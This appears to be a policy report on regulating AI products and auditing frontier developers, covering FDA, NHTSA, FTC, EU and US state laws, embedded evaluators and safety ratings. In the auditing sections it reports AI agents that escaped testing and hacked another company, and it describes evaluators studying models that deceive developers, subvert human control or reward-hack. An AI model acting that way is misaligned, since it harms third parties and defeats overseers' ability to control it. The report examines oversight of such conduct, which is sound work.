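| Medical devices | Software meant for diagnosis or treatment, unless the law exempts it | Comparison with an existing device, or clinical evidence | FDA, usually before sale | Warning letter, recall, seizure, court order |
| Vehicles | Sale of a vehicle or its equipment | The maker's own certification | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), after sale | Recall, civil penalty |
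| Banking | A bank's use of a statistical model in important business | Testing, validation and monitoring | The bank, then government examiners | None for departing from the guidance; orders for unsafe practices |
| Consumer protection | A misleading claim or an unfair practice | Proof of what the company claimed | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), after the event | Order or injunction; penalties for breaking an order |

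#### Medical devices

The FDA has authority over software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends on its intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excluded software for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, such software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

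- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a laboratory result or clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its advice. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results, but the same program remains a regulated device if it predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

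Most AI devices are in the FDA's moderate-risk class. Their makers usually file a "510(k)" notification, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a "de novo" request, and a high-risk device needs full approval supported by clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none appeared to use generative AI. In March, however, the agency gave a patient-facing app from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but does not permit sale.

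The approval system assumes that a device will stay largely the same, which suits a metal implant better than software. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to agree to certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely impact. For example, the FDA might agree that a company can retrain its software on scans from new hospitals as long as accuracy stays above a stated level. The company could then make that change without another submission, but it would normally need one to use the software to diagnose a different disease.

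The FDA also compares a product's advertising with what the agency authorised. Exer Labs had clearance for an app that analyses patients' movements, but the company claimed on its website that the app could screen for and treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Medtech Insight's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company had to change its marketing or stop distribution until it had full approval. Hogan Lovells' *FDA enforcement against SeniorLife, Whoop signal new line in the sand* describes two further warning letters in 2025 as a clear escalation. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's updated guidance on wellness products and decision support has since moved somewhat towards deregulation.

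#### Vehicles

NHTSA does not approve a car or its software before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but don't specify how reliably driving software must recognise a pedestrian. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards written for human drivers. Its maker can apply for a temporary exemption, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

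NHTSA relies heavily on evidence from vehicles already on the road. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. If it sees a pattern, it can open an investigation, demand records and eventually order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect itself must tell the agency within five working days.

Software recalls can be quick. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the fix over the internet. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following April into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's approach gets new technology onto the road faster than the FDA's would, but the public bears more of the risk while the regulator gathers evidence.

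#### Finance

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating the chance that a borrower will default. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing these models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes the new principles, under which a bank should test a model during development, have it validated, compare its predictions with what happened, and apply similar care to products it buys. The guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

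The banking regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, but not a chatbot that explains loans to customers. The guidance is unenforceable, and the regulators have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to solve many of the problems themselves.

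Other banking laws still apply to the chatbot. A lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, whatever software it used, and regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. A developer selling to banks should therefore expect detailed questions even without dedicated rules for generative AI.

#### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, though not against banks. It doesn't approve products, but it expects companies to have evidence for their claims. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to settle.

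The FTC is now applying the same general law to frontier developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later Axios reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News.

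The subpoenas seek marketing materials, information on privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC reportedly also plans to question senior executives and send demands to other AI companies. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC may compare what the developers promised with what their models did.

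Deception may be easier to prove than unfairness. To call the attack on Hugging Face unfair, the FTC would have to show that it caused consumers substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general law it enforces, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

Politics may also limit the inquiry. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American industry's leadership than with regulation.

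### High-risk systems in the EU and existing regulators in the UK

The EU's AI Act adds requirements to the product laws that already apply. Its high-risk rules cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to, and the Omnibus gave each group its own date:

- From **2 December 2027**, the rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and triage of emergency patients.
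- From **2 August 2028**, they apply to AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as many medical devices and lifts.

Most providers in the Annex III group can assess their own systems. In the product group, a notified body, usually a private organisation paid by the manufacturer, checks the product before sale. National market surveillance authorities take over once it is on the market. They can demand documents, test a system and order its provider to correct or withdraw it. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is the same as for general-purpose models.

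Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with a chatbot unless that is obvious, as WSGR Data Advisor explains. The postponement did not change older laws, so AI in a medical device must already meet the EU's medical device rules.

Britain relies on its existing regulators, which apply existing duties to AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical software, the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. Financial firms, for example, must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers when they use AI. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading claims without going to court, which is a stronger initial sanction than the FTC normally has.

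### A hospital triage assistant

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that questions arriving patients, searches their records and advises a nurse how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The assistant runs on another company's general-purpose model.

In the United States this product is a medical device. It fails the FDA's fourth condition because the nurse, who makes the final decision, has little time in an emergency to examine the basis for the software's output. A 510(k) notification would be difficult because there appears to be no authorised generative device to compare the product with. The maker would probably need a de novo request or full approval.

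In the EU, the assistant is both a medical device and an emergency triage system on the Annex III list. The requirements for the two categories take effect on different dates, and the cautious choice is to be ready by the earlier one, December 2027. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving most AI requirements for medical devices into medical device law, so the maker should also check the status of that proposal.

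| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model | CAISI may test it if its developer agrees | The AI Office supervises its developer |
| 2. Classification | The assistant's maker decides whether it is a device and can ask the FDA | The maker works out its device class and whether it is high-risk |
| 3. Testing | The maker tests the whole assistant on patient cases | The maker does the same and prepares the technical file |
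| 4. Before sale | The FDA reviews the evidence | A notified body reviews the evidence |
| 5. In use | The hospital checks that it works for its own patients and staff | The hospital does the same and, under the AI Act, must assign trained people to oversee it |
| 6. After sale | The FDA receives reports of injuries; the FTC can examine advertising | National authorities investigate incidents |

#### What the testing has to show

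The assistant can fail by sending an emergency patient to the waiting room or by treating too many minor cases as emergencies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a true emergency. If the assistant catches 90% of them and correctly clears 80% of the other patients, it misses 5 emergencies and raises 235 alarms, of which 190 are false and only 45, or 19%, are real. The maker could tune it to be more cautious, so that it catches 98% of emergencies but clears only 60% of the other patients. It would then miss 1 emergency but raise 380 false alarms, which could delay care for the people who need it most.

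A small test can't show that missed emergencies are rare. Even if the assistant catches all 150 true emergencies in a test, its real miss rate could still be as high as about 2% at the 95% confidence level (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). If one patient in 20 has an emergency, the maker would need records from about 3,000 patients to find those 150. CAISI's tests of the underlying model would not provide any of these figures.

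The FDA has not settled how it will judge such products. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper, not even draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's main idea as assessing a device somewhat as clinicians are assessed. The maker would first test the device's knowledge, communication and safety behaviour, then confirm its performance with clinical evidence. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside staff on real cases but its advice doesn't affect anyone's care.

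The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. For now, the maker of the triage assistant has to discuss its evidence with the FDA case by case.

#### What the model's developer must pass on

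EU law already requires the model's developer to give companies building on the model information about it, including its abilities and limits, the tasks it is meant for, its input and output formats and how to integrate it. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer and the assistant's maker must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply.

The United States has no equivalent general duty. The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file about a model, and that a device maker could cite the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) says that submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its product was safe and effective.

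The assistant's maker therefore needs a contract that covers more than the law does. It should ask for:

- the exact model version, and how long the developer will keep it available
- notice before any change to the model or its filters, with enough time to repeat the tests
- known weaknesses, including differences between languages
- prompt warnings of security flaws and incidents
- an account of where patients' data goes and whether the developer trains on it

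### Where gaps and overlaps arise

#### Updates after approval

A change control plan works well when the same company writes the plan and makes the change. The triage assistant's maker may not control updates to the underlying model, or even know about them. An update that makes the model better at programming could also make it less cautious about chest pain. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The maker can stay on a fixed version and run the same patient cases on any replacement before switching.

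The EU has a similar arrangement. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Neither arrangement helps much if a model suddenly becomes unavailable, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. Switching a medical device to a fallback model may itself need approval, so a hospital should be able to return to triage by its own staff.

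#### General chatbots used for advice

People can ask a general chatbot about chest pain or a pension without using a medical or financial product. Medical device law depends largely on the maker's intended use, so it may not apply to a company that makes no medical claims, even if many customers ask its chatbot medical questions. Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's January guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. The banking guidance doesn't cover general chatbots because it applies to banks' own models and excludes generative AI.

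The FTC could act if a developer exaggerated how reliable the chatbot's advice was, but it might have little to challenge if the company warned users not to rely on that advice. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA recognises that a conversation may start with general information and gradually become an instruction. A regulator that judged only the product's label would miss that change. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that adopts a general chatbot for emergency triage would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

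#### Regulators without enough technical staff

Sector regulators know their industries, but few can test a frontier model the way UK AISI does. The FDA is considering whether qualified outside organisations could run some benchmarks, maintain test data or judge a device's answers. The agency would then need fewer staff for this work, but it would have to ensure that evaluators did not depend on manufacturers for future work and have enough expertise to notice a poor evaluation.

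The problem may be worse in the EU, where authorities in 27 countries need AI specialists and many will compete for the same ones. An authority without these specialists could check that a provider's documents are complete but might struggle to judge the quality of the tests behind them.

#### When two regulators act

When regulators' responsibilities overlap, companies mostly lose time. If the triage assistant's advertising claimed too much, the FDA could object that the maker had gone beyond its authorisation, and the FTC could call the same advertisement deceptive. An incident in a European hospital might involve the device authority and the data protection authority, as well as the AI Office if the fault came from the model. The maker and the model's developer should agree beforehand who reports an incident and who keeps the evidence.

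### A single AI regulator or sector rules

The best argument for a single regulator is that one model can underlie thousands of products. If an update makes the model too ready to agree with users, a hospital assistant, a bank's chatbot and a school tutor may all get worse at once. Each sector regulator would see a few odd cases, while a single regulator could recognise the common cause and order the developer to fix it. A single regulator could also bring scarce specialists together and cover general chatbots that belong to no sector. These advantages support the call for a single AI regulator that a British parliamentary committee made in September.

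The best argument for sector rules is that the same error can be trivial in one product and deadly in another. Missing 2% of cases may be tolerable in software that suggests films, but not in software that looks for heart attacks. A medical regulator has doctors, injury reports and experience comparing products with alternative treatments. An AI regulator would have to acquire these for every industry. It would also have to decide which products count as AI, so two braking systems that could cause the same crash might have different regulators because only one uses a neural network.

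The Congressional Research Service reports disagreement over how to regulate AI in American health care. Some people want to give the FDA new powers or other agencies a role, while others think current law is flexible enough. Some would regulate generative AI more like a health care provider than a medical device.

Sector regulators should keep the final decision on products, because judging what error rate is acceptable requires knowing how the product is used. They are less equipped to examine the underlying model, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try. A central technical body could examine the model and warn every affected regulator when it finds a fault. The EU's division of work between the AI Office and national authorities is closest to this, though it will work only if they share information quickly. In the United States, CAISI could give the FDA and NHTSA similar help,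 but not for many products on its present budget.

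## Hiring outside auditors and meeting US state laws

Sector regulators examine finished products, and CAISI tests frontier models only when their developers agree. Neither routinely checks how a frontier developer runs its safety work. In the United States, external auditors, usually under contract to the developer, are largely taking on that task. California and New York have also passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

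### Why governments rely on auditors

Governments are short of specialists, including at CAISI and in the EU AI Office's safety unit. Outside auditors add expertise that the state doesn't have to recruit or pay for. They also suit an American administration that wants companies to regulate themselves.

Developers have their own reason to hire outside auditors, because some evidence about a model's risks could help an attacker or a competitor. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all of this evidence, so it lets outsiders study it and publish their conclusions.

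A test of a model measures what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold, while an audit of practices checks whether the company follows its own safety rules and whether those rules work. Suppose a developer requires that software monitor every AI agent during training and that staff review each alert within a day. A tester would try to get an agent past the monitor. An auditor would check whether the monitor was running and what staff did about each alert in a sample.

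Sampling can miss errors here too. If staff handled all 60 alerts in a random sample correctly, they could still have mishandled about 5% of all alerts, at the 95% confidence level (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). That would be 500 out of 10,000 alerts.

A developer needs checks on whether it follows its rules as well as tests of its models, because a company can fully comply with a weak rule, and a model can pass every test while staff ignore the alerts it sets off.

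### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

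1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

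The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could hire auditors who work to very different standards and both claim to have honored the accord.

The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, after officials met the companies. CNA (2026) quotes its statement, which gives these dates:

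- By **31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By **31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

This timetable leaves little time for an audit. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and the committee could hold its first review before the auditor has found anything. In January, the committee will therefore mostly learn whether the company has set up the four layers, and it would need to meet again later in 2027 to judge whether they work.

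### What the state laws require

State laws still apply alongside the accord. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the day after the accord's first deadline. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so a developer can prepare for both laws together.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
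|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports |
| What they file | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use of models | Registration details; serious incidents within 72 hours |
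| State body | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general enforces the law | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's computing threshold for frontier models is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so its developer would have the extra duties in the EU, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

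SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire an auditor, but the developer's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these roughly as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer can use one document for several laws. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and also covers the EU's Code of Practice.

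Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Bills can change a great deal before becoming law, so a developer should check the current text of both, and of Illinois's SB 315 on frontier AI, before planning an audit around them.

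#### A lawsuit under older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit claims public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses in general. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

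SB 53 may be a poor fit for this case. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its conduct shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers might meet neither condition. The older law requires neither, but its civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change how the company tests models would matter far more. Bonk reported in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) that Bonta accuses the company of making agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

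The suit also gives developers a reason to take audits seriously. If an auditor warns that a monitor doesn't work and the company does nothing, the warning could become evidence against the company. A company worried about this might ask its auditor to put less in writing, so the contract should require written findings.

#### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal law to replace state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states' rules stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

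The draft Great American AI Act would override many state AI laws. Whether it passes may not affect Bonta's case, because a federal law that overrode only AI-specific state laws could leave general consumer law in place. Developers should prepare for New York's January date.

### How an engagement works

Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises or systems for weeks or months, whereas pre-deployment testers may see only the model.

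Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October, with METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. CNA reported them in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave. Both have published some terms of their arrangements, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

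| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
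| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |

#### Scope and access

The developer and the auditor first agree on a question narrow enough for evidence to answer, unlike "Is the company safe?" Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI used its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

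METR has a less rigid brief at OpenAI. It will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and set its own priorities within that run. This is useful because an evaluator limited to problems the company already knows about is unlikely to discover new ones.

How much an evaluator can assess depends on its access. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI's evaluators face tighter limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who noted that none of these evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research,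 Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can also ask to speak to more people. But Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company tied the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it sets no level of access. Mowshowitz still welcomes the work because OpenAI accepted it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

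#### Independence terms

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can check for security problems and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will see valuable secrets, but they could also give a company an excuse to reject a known critic. An evaluator should therefore publish how many of its people the company rejected.

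Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that their main audience is OpenAI's staff. This work could make the models safer, but it would be weak evidence for the independent assessment OpenAI promised under the accord.

#### Findings and remedies

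The outside review of the Hugging Face attack shows how little reviewers can examine in a short visit. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reviewers deserve credit for disclosing this, but their report is best treated as a useful first account rather than a full audit.

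An evaluator's findings don't oblige the developer to change anything. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee can press for a fix, as intended under the accord's fourth layer. A better contract would also require the developer to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date and let the evaluator check the fix.

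#### Publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as talks went on. It can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, still need its approval.

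OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal.

More seriously, Transluce has agreed not to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, OpenAI's board committee would learn of it but the public would not. Transluce will at least list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

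### Whether an auditor can be independent of its client

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but the evaluators are less independent. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. An AI developer chooses its auditor, usually pays it and can decline to invite it back. An auditor that wants more work therefore has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to.

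Refusing payment solves only part of this problem. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI still decides what Transluce can see, and the two have yet to settle the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. Access to unreleased models is valuable to a research organisation, so the fear of losing it could influence a report as much as the fear of losing a fee.

The public register proposed in AB 1405 would let buyers and officials see who does this work and give people somewhere to report misconduct. It would cost little and is worth having, but registered auditors would still depend on their clients, so the register would be more useful if it also recorded the terms of each engagement. Transluce plans to disclose its operating conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a state could require similar disclosure from all auditors.

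Auditors would have a stronger reason to be careful if people harmed by a model could sue them for negligently approving the developer's controls. But small non-profits might be unable to get insurance, and could leave the field or write reports so narrow that nobody could rely on them. SB 813, by contrast, would originally have given certified developers legal protection, which would have made lenient certifiers more attractive to them.

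Rotation would require a developer to change auditors after a fixed term. An auditor that can't be reappointed has less to gain from pleasing the client. But few organisations can do the work, and METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. A new team also needs months to learn how a company's systems work. Terms of two or three years, with no early dismissal except for misconduct, would protect the auditor and reduce how often that knowledge is lost.

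Public funding addresses the conflict most directly, provided the developer also loses the right to choose its auditor. All large developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire an auditor for each one. In the United States, that body would need protection from political pressure, given how the White House has treated CAISI. The auditor would also need a legal right to see internal models and speak to staff in private, because a developer that can't choose its auditor might otherwise share very little with it. Even then, Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

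## How a developer comes to be recognised as a safety leader

A company gains a reputation as a safety leader from its legal standing, its working relationships with evaluators, and how outsiders judge its ratings, research and disclosures. These can be good evidence of careful work, but none of them is official approval. CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office do not award the title of "safety leader" or rank developers by safety.

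Government evaluators publish some comparisons that readers could mistake for safety rankings. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale of ability, and UK AISI reports how many simulated attacks each model completes. If a model completes more attacks than others, that is a reason for more caution about it. A testing agreement isn't an endorsement, since CAISI's tests have no pass mark, and NIST warns that naming a product on its separate evaluation platform doesn't imply endorsement.

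### Three sources of recognition

A developer's legal standing depends on which duties it has accepted and fulfilled. It might have signed the EU's Code of Practice or published the safety framework that California requires. Outsiders then know that it has made commitments a regulator can check, but it may be no safer than its competitors, since a company that obeys the law may be doing only the minimum.

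A working relationship with evaluators develops over several releases. Meta was not among the developers that Axios listed in May 2026 as having agreements with CAISI. An agreement means more if the developer gives testers a version of the model without safeguards, allows them weeks instead of days to test it and fixes the problems they find, but the public rarely learns whether the developer did so.

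A developer's reputation for safety comes from outside ratings, published research and disclosure. Other scientists can repeat published research, but it may not describe what a company does with its products. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic published work on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed. Researchers who later rated the company's safety policy couldn't tell whether this was still a regular practice or an experiment it had dropped.

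These sources of recognition overlap. One of the main ratings gives credit for signing the Code of Practice and for outside testing before release. A company that advertises its signature, its government tests and its high rating is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice.

### The main outside ratings

#### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and could decide how to weight the indicators within each area. The six areas count equally towards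 the overall score.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the C+ threshold of 2.3. It had scored 2.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the summer before. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same year, a drop much too large for a grade boundary to explain, although the institute added indicators in between.

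The index covers more of a company's conduct than the other ratings, but much of its evidence comes from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It surveyed all nine companies, and five answered. The indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could have excellent safety practices and still reject that call. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

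#### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, rates only a developer's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have different weights, but they are grouped into four areas that count equally: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

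Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median developer 18%. These scores are low partly because SaferAI chose an ambitious standard. But a developer that copied the best of the 12 developers' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%. The paper covers frameworks from before February 2026, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A developer could set its danger threshold too high for any model to reach in time and still get credit for having one. It could also break its promises. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them.

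SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which then came third with 24%. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But it would be better if someone else rated frameworks that SaferAI has worked on.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

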